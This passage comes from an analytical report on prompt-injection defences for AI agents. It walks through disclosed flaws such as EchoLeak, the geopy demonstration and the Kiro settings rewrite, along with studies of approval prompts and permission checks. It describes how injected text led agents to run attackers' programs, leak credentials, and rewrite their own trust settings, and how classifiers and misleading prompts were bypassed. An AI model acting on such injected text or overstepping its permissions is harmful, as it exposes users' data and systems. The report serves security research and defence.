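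One advantage of central control is that when a vendor fixes a weakness in a hosted model, every installation can benefit at once, whereas a company would have to retrain its employees one by one. But attackers can start testing the new version the day it comes out.

### When error rates can be multiplied

Vendors often answer these worries by adding layers, such as the probe and the classifier in Claude Code. If each of two layers misses 5% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 0.25% get through both. The correct calculation is:

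P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Multiplying the two published rates is valid only if layer B catches the same share of the attacks that get past layer A as it does of attacks in general. If B misses half of the attacks that get past A, 2.5% get through. If it misses all of them, 5% get through, the same as with A alone.

For Codex, the simple multiplication greatly underestimates how often attacks succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol with full access failed on 19.03% of Trajectory Labs' attempts, and OpenAI had measured a 0.7% miss rate for the reviewer on synthetic prompt injections. Multiplying the two rates gives a predicted attack success rate of 0.13% with Auto-review on. The actual rate was 5.83%, more than 40 times higher.

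This comparison is rough because OpenAI tested a different set of attacks and may have used a different version of the reviewer. But even OpenAI's 9.8% miss rate for a broader range of injections predicts only 1.9%. Some harmful actions in Trajectory Labs' test may also never have reached the reviewer, and the reviewer's miss rate doesn't cover those.

A developer can avoid the problem by testing the whole system together, or by testing each layer on the attacks that beat the one before it. Differences between layers also help, especially differences in what they read. Claude Code keeps tool results from the classifier, which is a better reason to expect separate failures than having two different models read the same text. Both layers can still fail on the same action, as with the stranger's address for Bob.

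When a model fails, layers that don't depend on a model's judgement are less likely to fail with it. In the 500-round tests, an output filter of this kind leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on a model eventually failed. The filter had an easier job than an approver, since it only had to stop protected information from getting out.

Even layers of defense that fail independently on a test set may not stop an adaptive attacker, who can search for a text that gets past all of them at once. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined with the model's own resistance.

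### What a higher cost is worth

Defenders can reply that no defense is perfect and that security often means making an attack take more effort than it is worth. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They recommend detectors as a useful but limited layer, because detectors are easy to install and block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

How much this is worth depends on the number of targets. Let C be the cost of finding a working attack, c the cost of delivering it to one target, N the number of targets, q the chance of success against each, and v the value of a success to the attacker. The attack pays if:

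q × v > C/N + c

An extra layer may raise C, lower q, or both. A higher C may be enough to deter a stranger who wants one particular document. But someone who can reuse the attack on 10,000 installations incurs C only once, so C/N is tiny. A lower q still helps, because it reduces the number of victims at any scale.

The number of extra attempts an attacker needs is modest in published tests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median from 13 attempts to 46, which an automated attacker can easily make. It also lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 71%, which is more useful. But the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%, so PIGuard hindered users more than it hindered the attacker.

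A low error rate hinders attackers more when they can't practise. An attacker who has to experiment on the victim's own agent gets little feedback, and each failure may alert someone. Auto mode's limit of three consecutive blocks helps in that situation, but it does much less against an attacker who can buy a subscription, find a working attack in private and send it to the victim once.

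## Failures in deployed tools

Trajectory Labs' test measured how often attacks succeeded. It reveals less about which part of a product fails, because a deployed product adds credentials, settings and default permissions that most tests leave out. Security researchers have examined several deployed tools in enough detail to identify which decision went wrong, what information the decision-maker had, and whose authority it used.

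Most of these flaws have a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Many also have a severity score from 0 to 10, based on how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do.

### An outside email and a company's private files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's data. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, this includes emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and SharePoint documents. In January 2025, the security group Aim Labs reported a flaw called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) to Microsoft. A stranger could send an employee an email and later receive private data from Copilot, without the employee clicking on anything.

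When the email came up in Copilot's work, the model had to decide what to do with its text. It could see both the email and the private data, but had no reliable way to keep the email from influencing how it handled the data. Copilot was acting with the authority of the employee, who was allowed to read all of that data, so a permission check on each file would have passed. Aim Labs' researchers, quoted by TechRepublic, said that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. This is the same confused deputy problem that Hardy described, with a mailbox in place of his billing file.

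The attack also had to send the data out of the company. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), Copilot did not properly isolate material with different levels of trust, and the attack bypassed its content security policy, which limits the outside sites a page may contact. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. All of those products combined private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, so removing any one of these would have stopped the leak.

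Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft's description, reproduced by Spain's cybersecurity institute in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), calls it "AI command injection" that allows an attacker to disclose information over a network. GCVE, another vulnerability catalogue, puts it in the general category for software that fails to neutralise special elements in its output, which fits SQL injection better than an attack on a language model.

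Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers in May 2025, according to the security company Field Effect, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use. Because Copilot is a hosted service, the fix reached everyone at once, but outsiders can't inspect what Microsoft changed or tell whether the fix blocks the whole class of attack or only this route.

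### A security review that ran the attacker's program

Copilot leaked data that it was allowed to read. A coding agent can also run programs, so a wrong decision about text can give an attacker control of the user's whole computer. On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, published a demonstration of this. They added their own files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for map coordinates, and asked Claude Code and Codex to perform security testing on it. Both agents ran the researchers' program without asking the user.

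The demonstration covered four versions of Claude Code (2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199) in auto mode, with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 as the model. It also covered Codex 0.142.4 in Auto-review with GPT-5.5. The Hacker News (2026) points out that these are only the versions the researchers tested, and that there is no safe version to upgrade to.

Two trust decisions failed. The agent decided that the program was a normal part of the review after reading the attacker's description of it in the library's documentation. The approver then decided that the program was safe to run. The same attack got past the approvers in both Claude Code and Codex, although the two can receive different information. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive tool results, so its input was probably little more than a request for security testing and a command that looked like security testing. Codex's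 reviewer can receive tool results, but in this case they came from the attacker's library.

More careful reading did not prevent the mistake either. In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files were not part of the published library, and Opus 4.8 recognised that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway. Most of the classifier misses that Anthropic examined followed a similar pattern.

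The program ran on the host machine with the user's authority. The researchers did not try to gain further privileges or reach other computers. According to The Hacker News, no sandbox restricted the program, though Codex normally has one. The AI Now Institute doesn't specify whether the program ran inside that sandbox, which would be a smaller failure, or the reviewer approved a request to leave it.

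Milanov and Khlaaf repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no success rate, so their result can't be compared with the percentages from larger tests. It does show that the attack transfers between models, because they wrote it for Sonnet 4.6 and it worked without changes on the three other models.

Neither company's vulnerability programme covers this kind of finding, but the researchers informed both anyway and offered to help reproduce it. Neither had answered a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*. At the time, users had to turn on auto mode themselves. It is now the default, so any remaining weakness also affects people who never chose the setting.

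The demonstration was also meant as an argument about policy. A US executive order in June had promoted the use of AI in cyber defence, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir had programmes with the same aim. The AI Now Institute considers agents unfit for safety-critical and national security work, because no change to the model will make it reliably separate data from instructions. It advises against letting any agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. It also doubts that requiring human approval would help, because people under time pressure tire of approval prompts.

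Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees about the model but disagrees with the conclusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames combining untrusted data, the power to run commands and a sensitive environment in one process, with only a classifier as a guard. He would separate these three elements and keep using AI for defence.

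The evidence fits Mahammadli's narrower conclusion better, because Milanov and Khlaaf tested the arrangement he considers flawed. Their case against sandboxes rests on flaws that others had found, such as CVE-2026-39861 in Claude Code's sandbox. Those flaws are real, but a sandbox makes an attack harder by requiring a second flaw. The institute's advice still makes sense for anyone who can't set up that separation, which probably includes many of the small teams that most want an agent to check their code.

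### Safe commands with public output

A person using Claude Code might notice something odd, but many companies also run coding agents unattended, in automated workflows on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. When someone files a bug report or proposes a change, which anyone can do on a public project, the workflow starts an agent to read it. The workflow often has the credentials for building and publishing the software.

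Elad Meged of Novee Security tested such workflows at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2026, using the vendors' own repositories and default settings. He first disclosed the findings in late July and presented them in full at the Black Hat conference in August. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he describes how two decisions, neither wrong on its own, together expose a company's secrets. The harness approves a command because it looks safe, and the workflow then publishes the command's output on a public page by default.

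Whoever wrote the first rule was probably thinking of a private session, where a command that only reads data shows it to its owner. In a public thread, the same command shows the data to everyone. The check on the command had no information about where the output would go, and the publishing step had none about what the output contained.

Anthropic patched Claude Code's workflow repeatedly while Meged was testing it. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, recounts three successive flaws, each found after the patch for the one before:

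- Claude Code put commands through 23 security checks, but they treated part of one command as harmless text that another program then acted on. The attacker's code ran.
- Anthropic removed the agent's access to the command shell. Meged then obtained secrets through read commands that Claude Code approved automatically.
- Claude Code's web tool could fetch anything from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, without asking. Requests to an attacker's pages there could carry secrets out.

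Only the last flaw has a public record. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, Anthropic had approved the site's whole domain in advance, and the approval applied even if the user had restricted the agent's tools. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. Its severity score is 6.0, or medium. Press reports called the findings as a group critical, but the score covers only this flaw, and the earlier ones were more useful to an attacker.

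Each of Anthropic's fixes closed the hole Meged had reported, and Anthropic paid him for every round. He doesn't think the fixes were careless, but each one also showed him where the new boundary was, and so where to look next. In an article of 5 June, Microsoft's security researchers describe a similar gap they found in the same product (Microsoft, 2026). Claude Code could remove secrets from the environment in which shell commands ran, but its file-reading tool had no such isolation and could reach the workflow's Anthropic key.

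Google's Gemini CLI had two flaws that were simpler and more serious. Google's advisory, listed in the same database as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (OSV, 2026), rates their severity at 10.0, the maximum. First, when the program ran without a user, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it, even if a stranger had supplied the folder's contents. Second, in the mode that approves actions automatically, it ignored the operator's detailed list of permitted commands, so an operator who allowed one harmless command in effect allowed every command.

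From version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI applies the list in that mode and loads a folder's settings only if someone has explicitly marked the folder as trusted. Google accepted that this would break some existing workflows. The new default is clearly better, but operators who handle untrusted input are told to secure their workflow and then set the same trust marker as everyone else. The software can't verify from the marker that they secured the workflow first.

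In OpenAI's workflow, the two decisions came from two runs of the same agent, Codex, in a shared folder. The second run had more privileges. Codex reads standing instructions about a project from a file called AGENTS.md. A stranger's text could lead the first run to change this file, which the second run then loaded as trusted. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs and now documents the file as an untrusted input. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports the researchers' warning that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable, since OpenAI's change applies only to its own repository.

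Meged proposes checking trust again when a later step uses something, instead of relying on an earlier label such as "read-only" or "pre-approved". That seems right for all three products, though it would take developers a lot of work to trace every output to every place it might end up.

### An agent that could change its own settings

AGENTS.md influenced Codex only through the model, which had to read and follow its instructions. Other files control the harness directly, so an agent that can write to them can change its own limits. This happened in Kiro, a programming environment from Amazon Web Services (AWS) with a built-in agent.

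AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), a bulletin of 2 June, reports that in versions before 0.11, the agent's file-writing tool could write to files whose contents the environment runs automatically. A stranger's text could therefore cause commands to run the next time the developer opened the folder. AWS fixed this in version 0.11 and credited the security company Cymulate. The official record, MITRE's *Kiro IDE Insufficient File Write Restrictions to Execution-Sensitive Paths* (2026), classifies the flaw as an incorrect assignment of permissions to a critical resource, a category that is not specific to AI.

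A related flaw never received a CVE number. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes joint research by the security companies Intezer and Kodem on the file that lists which outside tools Kiro should start. Kiro's agent could rewrite that file without approval, and Kiro then started whatever the file listed, even though the user had approved only fetching a web page. Sometimes a dialog asked about the changed settings, but Kiro loaded them whatever the user answered. The attack took one or two attempts. The researchers reported the flaw in February 2026, AWS announced a fix on 3 April, and Fishbein confirmed that version 0.11.130 was safe.

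In both flaws, fixed code made the critical decision about whether the agent could write to a particular file without asking. The code protected some files but not the ones involved here. It could have protected them without interpreting the web page or the model's intentions, because no text from a stranger should have been able to change those files without review. The programs that then ran had all the authority of the developer's account.

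The security blog Embrace The Red had already reported flaws of this kind to AWS on 15 July 2025, the day Kiro came out, and AWS fixed them within three weeks. The blog's post, *AWS Kiro*, recommended that Kiro ask before writing files and that AWS move sensitive settings from the project folder to the user's own profile. Moving the settings isn't enough by itself, because in the flaw that Intezer and Kodem found, the settings were in the user's profile and the agent could write there too.

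### Attacks seen in the wild

Researchers produced all of these failures, and nobody has shown that criminals used them. Reports on EchoLeak found no malicious use, and the geopy attack was a laboratory demonstration. Gridinsoft's *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution* notes that the Intezer research doesn't establish active exploitation. For the workflow flaws, PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* reports only that no *widespread* exploitation had been confirmed when Meged disclosed them.

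The broadest evidence about real attackers in 2026 comes from Google's search for text aimed at AI systems in Common Crawl, a public web archive that adds a snapshot of 2–3 billion pages each month. Little of what Google found was sophisticated. According to a summary by daily.dev, most of it was pranks, experiments and attempts to influence search rankings. Some was meant to steal data or cause destruction. Malicious finds rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects the number and quality of attacks to grow as agents become more capable.

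The security firm Forcepoint published similar examples in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes hidden web content that attackers use for fraud.

The scan counts injections on web pages but doesn't measure how many succeed. Agents may never read a given injection, or may ignore it. The scan also leaves out most social media and sites that require a login, and it can't include private email, which was the route in EchoLeak. So it may overstate the harm from the pages it covers and miss the places where a serious attacker would work.

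In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, added an instruction for AI coding agents to delete the project's tests and code. The AI Now Institute reports that Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, while other agents did not. This is evidence in favour of Claude Code's defences, although the instruction was crude and was not disguised as part of the user's task.

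Attackers already poison open-source software on a large scale. The AI Now Institute cites two compromises from spring 2026, one of the PyTorch Lightning library and another that affected more than 5,500 GitHub repositories. Neither depended on fooling an agent, but both show that criminals can get their text into code that agents will read, the part of the geopy demonstration that might otherwise seem far-fetched.

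The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because victims may not notice the theft. Meged says his final method of extracting secrets from Claude Code didn't connect to an attacker's server, change any files or leave any log entries. A company that lost its keys that way might blame something else.

### Errors of judgement and errors in code

In most of these failures, a model acted on a stranger's text and ordinary code failed to block the consequences, so prompt injection is only part of the explanation.

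| Case | The model's error | The error in ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Acted on an outside email | Weak isolation of private data, and a gap in the limits on outside connections |
| Geopy demonstration | Agent ran the attacker's program and approver allowed it | None known |
| Claude Code workflow | Acted on a stranger's bug report | Checks that misread a command, automatic approval of reads with public output, and a whole domain approved in advance |
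| Gemini CLI, command list | Acted on a stranger's text | List ignored in one mode |
| Gemini CLI, folder trust | None needed | Settings loaded from a folder that a stranger could fill |
| Codex workflow | First run changed the instruction file | Second run loaded the file as trusted |
| Kiro | Wrote a stranger's settings | No protection for files that start programs |

The geopy demonstration is the purest failure of judgement and the only one without a patch. For the others, the vendor made a specific change. For example, Anthropic can state that Claude Code 2.1.163 no longer approves every page on Hugging Face, and anyone can check this. No vendor could similarly guarantee that an approver will never again mistake an attacker's program for a security tool.

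Gemini CLI's folder trust could give an attacker control without the attacker having to fool a model. According to OSV, malicious settings in the folder were enough. Even a model immune to prompt injection would not have prevented this, so better models won't remove the need for sound software around them.

These cases also show the limits of fixed rules. Across these tools, ordinary code fell short of all three of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. Kiro's agent could tamper with the settings that governed it. Gemini CLI skipped its command list in one mode. Claude Code's 23 checks were evidently too complicated for anyone to be sure that they interpreted a command the same way as the program that ran it.

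Better programming would fix those three problems, but not the approval of Hugging Face. In that case, the code correctly enforced its rule, but the rule wrongly assumed that one trustworthy party controls everything on a domain. Strangers can publish on Hugging Face, so even a proof that the code enforced the rule would not have stopped the secrets from leaking.

Several of the vendors also relied on lists of what is dangerous, such as files an agent must not change. Such lists are never complete, as Hardy saw with his compiler, and Kiro's agent reached files that AWS had not listed. A rule that permits only what someone has approved is safer, because it blocks anything its author forgets. Google's new treatment of folders follows this approach. Existing workflows lose their settings until an operator marks the folder as trusted, so the stranger gains nothing, though the operator is inconvenienced.

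## What human approval adds and where it fails

An obvious response to these failures is to ask the user before any risky action. For the office assistant's email, the user has two advantages over an approver model. They may know Bob's real address, and their answer settles whether they consent, which a model can only infer from earlier messages. But these advantages depend on the user reading the request and the request describing the action correctly.

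### How often people say yes

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August. Anthropic attributes this to *approval fatigue*, in which people who get many requests stop paying close attention to them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for the work ahead.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 98% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Plans also give people more to disagree with, and a user might reject one because of a design preference unrelated to security.

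Many users approve commands before knowing what they will be. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. It counted 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% who allowed any script in a language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

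Smaller studies found similar problems. Of the 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files; a few reports had both problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver, not growing trust. A tool that loosens its rules after many approvals could therefore be doing so because the user is fatigued.

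### One dangerous command among many

The best evidence for model approval comes from a controlled study by Anthropic. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

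| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

(The 137 and the 110 follow from the totals and the two disagreements that Anthropic reports.)

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

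The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second layer. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, well below their overall rate. If every command had needed approval from both, the miss rate would have fallen only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

One reason for caution is that Anthropic sells auto mode and was about to make it the default. Another is that the testers had no stake in the code, and someone who knows the environment is artificial has less reason to worry about damaging it. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, since the stakes were equally low at the start. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

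Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the 1,053 decisions would still be good evidence about people, but auto mode's 89% would be based on a handful of cases. Anthropic doesn't give a false-block rate for people or auto mode in this experiment either.

The choice of commands matters most, because they were clearly dangerous and the classifier is best at recognising danger. Its known weakness is judging consent, such as whether "clean up the PR" covers a force-push, and a tester in someone else's project could hardly have judged that either. Also, nobody had worded the commands to get past a classifier.

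Even if having a stake in the code had tripled the testers' catch rate, they would have caught less than half as many commands as auto mode. The study is convincing evidence that a model catches obviously destructive commands better than people who click through prompts. But it doesn't compare auto mode with someone who reads each request carefully, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

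### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic used a model to grade severity and consent in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm (7 or more out of 10) that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions did worse at every level of severity tested.

These developers were working on their own projects, so this comparison avoids the problem of stakes. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often (6.3 divided by 2.4), auto mode would be more harmful overall. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates.

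The grading could favour auto mode too. If the grading model interprets consent the way the classifier does, it will repeat some of the classifier's mistaken approvals and count those actions as requested. Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that a user's own rule allowed without review. The result supports the controlled study but is too weak to settle the matter alone.

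### Prompts that misdescribe the action

Even an attentive user can judge only what the approval prompt shows, and in many tools the agent writes that text. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) discusses an attack that the security company Checkmarx called "Lies-in-the-Loop". An attacker who has misled the agent can also influence the text that the user reads, so the user approves what looks like a harmless action while a different one runs. The vendors that Checkmarx informed considered this outside their threat models, the sets of attacks they undertake to prevent.

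An approval prompt can also mislead because ordinary code shows the wrong file. In July 2026, the cloud security company Wiz published *GhostApproval*, which covers its tests of six coding assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. It describes prompts that named a harmless-looking file in the project, while the approved edit changed a sensitive file outside it. In the worst cases, that file controlled who could log in to the user's computer.

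Some tools asked for approval too late or not at all. Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file first and let the user undo or reject the change afterward, and Augment made the change without asking. In Claude Code, the agent had identified the true target in its reasoning, but the approval prompt showed only the name of the project file.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had not announced a fix when Wiz published. Anthropic rejected the report, arguing that the user had chosen to trust the folder and had then approved the edit. It later told Wiz that version 2.1.32, released nine days before the report arrived, had added a warning for such files. Wiz says it tested the later version 2.1.42, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account. Anthropic's argument would be reasonable if the prompt had named the right file, but a user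 can't meaningfully consent to changing a file that the prompt never mentioned.

People are also poor at noticing when an attacker has compromised their agent. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with a compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong and 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could spot AI risks. In some scenarios, technical experts did worse than others, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. The study tested whole tasks, not permission prompts, so these rates don't apply directly to approvals.

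### Descriptions written by trusted code

Banks and makers of hardware wallets (devices that hold the keys to digital currency) met this problem earlier. A customer may confirm one payment on the screen while malicious software submits another. Their solution is a trusted display that gets the payment details directly from the component that will authorise the payment. Weng applies the same idea to agents and sets four conditions:

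- Code outside the agent's control writes the description from the intercepted action.
- The description includes every effect that matters for security, such as data leaving the machine.
- The agent can't alter the dialog or answer it.
- Only the exact action that the user approved can run.

For the flaw that Wiz found, this means working out which file an edit will really change before showing the prompt, and warning the user if that file is outside the project. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) does something similar for agents that use a web browser. In one test, a button labelled as saving a draft would have sent money. A prompt based on the label looked fine, while one based on the form's contents showed the recipient and the amount.

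*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) measured how much trusted displays help, though without human participants. When an agent lied about what it was doing, a simulated approver who compared the display with the task let through 54% of attacks if the display showed the agent's own description and 3% if it showed a trusted one. Fifteen language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks with the agent's description and 98% with the trusted one. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test used placeholder text instead of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been 2%.

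The benefit disappeared when the simulated approver believed the agent's explanation wherever it appeared. In that case, 54% of attacks still succeeded when the explanation appeared beside the trusted details, and removing it cut the rate to 5%. The explanation didn't mislead the language models in this way, but it is unknown whether it would mislead people, so hiding it until the user asks for it seems safer.

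Trusted code also has to interpret the action, which is fairly easy for an email with a recipient and an attachment but hard for a shell command. Weng built a prototype and tested it on 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary programs. It passed 10.0% as harmless. On 28,798 normal commands, it marked 87.0% as impossible to inspect, mostly because they used programs missing from its trusted list. It would have sent 95.9% of these normal commands to the user, who would soon approve them out of habit. A longer trusted list would mean fewer prompts but would let more misuse through.

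Even an accurate display would not be enough to protect Bob's document, because a user who sees the stranger's address but doesn't remember Bob's would have no reason to object. The prompt would also need to show that the address came from a page other people can edit, and that the user had never written to that address before.

### What makes an approval informative

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much this kind of background helps. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a report. The request shows the correct recipient and an ordinary file name, but not that the agent built the file from the full invoice data.

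Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each group used a different kind of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
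| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence. Stating the combined effect seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. It didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either format. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than a developer who sees one dangerous command a month.

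Better prompts take longer to read. At these speeds, 100 short prompts take about 27 minutes and 100 of the most informative ones take about 55, so good prompts are practical only if a product sends few of them. In OpenAI's sample from internal use, a person would need more than six and a half hours to judge all 720 requests at 33 seconds each, but only about four minutes to judge the seven that the reviewer refused.

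However, sending fewer prompts doesn't by itself make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group allowed or denied the actions one by one. For another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The last group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action.

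| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 18 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model first, then user | 10 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User's rules, then user | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, along with three that the task needed. Users approved nearly half of the unrequested ones. A person who reviews only what a model has flagged can't catch anything the model allowed, and the second stage of auto mode's classifier has the same limitation. The group with rules did worst, largely because 114 of their 140 rules were "ask", which only postponed the decision. That group's higher approval rate is harder to interpret, since people saw prompts only for actions they had chosen to be asked about.

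Yan's study used a simulation with no real consequences, and many of the unrequested actions were mild. Some participants may have wanted the assistant to phone the airport or add $12 travel insurance. Even so, participants who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The two tests differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but it may have helped that Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, all in plain language.

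Most products' approval prompts look nothing like that. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), they usually show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format in use. Some tools, such as the coding agent Devin, ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. The 39% rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people engage with them. Reviewing a plan is a good way to catch a misunderstanding, such as an agent intending to delete remote branches when the user meant local ones. But the plan wouldn't include the stranger's address, because the agent finds it only after the user approves the plan. The harness also has to check that later actions stay within the plan, because otherwise the approval doesn't limit them.

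Irreversible actions should have a separate prompt even when the user has approved the plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action. Yan proposes that reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown, during which the user can cancel them. This would save the user's attention for actions like payments, emails and permanent deletions.

But an undo button only helps if the user can reverse the change before an attacker exploits it. In Wiz's tests of Amazon Q and Windsurf, users could reverse the change afterwards, but an attacker could already have used it to log in. Li and colleagues found that warnings work best when they interrupt the task and are easy to check, while security notices often made people trust the agent more. For Bob's document, an effective prompt might stop the email and show that the address is new and came from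 the shared notes, alongside the address already in the user's contacts.

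## Permission checks outside the model

Ordinary code has to compare the stranger's address with the user's contacts before a confirmation prompt can flag it as new. Code can also use that comparison to refuse to send the email without asking anyone. The model then chooses which actions to attempt, and separate code decides which of them may run.

### Propose, then authorise

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, observe that agents commonly merge two decisions that other secure systems keep apart: which action to take, and whether anyone has authorised it. A *propose-then-authorise* design separates them again. For the office assistant's email, it works like this:

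1. The model writes a tool call, which the harness treats only as a request.
2. Code resolves the arguments to the exact values the tool will use, such as a full email address and a particular file.
3. A policy function checks those values against its rules and a record of earlier calls, then returns allow or deny.
4. If the answer is allow, the harness runs the tool with the values it checked. If not, the tool doesn't run and the model receives a refusal.

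Without step 2, a model could describe one thing and send another. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) prevents this by having the model refer to stored data through *handles*, which are names for values that can't change. The code looks up each handle itself, so the model can't submit a private report while claiming to send the public summary.

Let π(c, s) be the policy's answer to call c, given the record s of earlier calls. Then, for every possible output of the model:

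c runs only if π(c, s) = allow

If code outside the model checks every call against a policy, and both the code and the policy are correct, no model output can cause an action that the policy denies. This holds even if an attacker controls the model completely. A model that approves calls can't provide the same guarantee, because its answer depends on how it interprets the text it reads.

Each condition has failed in deployed tools: Gemini CLI skipped its command list, Claude Code's checks misread a command, and Claude Code's rule for Hugging Face was too broad. The policy is the hardest part to verify because it has to match what the user wants, and usually nobody has written that down.

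### From tool lists to task-bound capabilities

The simplest policy is a *tool allowlist*, which names the tools an agent may use but doesn't restrict their arguments. Argument checks also restrict the values in each call. A *task-bound capability* permits only one action on one resource, and only for the current task.

Suppose Bob works at the user's company and his address is in the user's contacts. A task-bound policy for the request might be:

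```
read_notes(meeting = "last meeting")                       once
search_files(folder = "Project documents")                 up to 3 times
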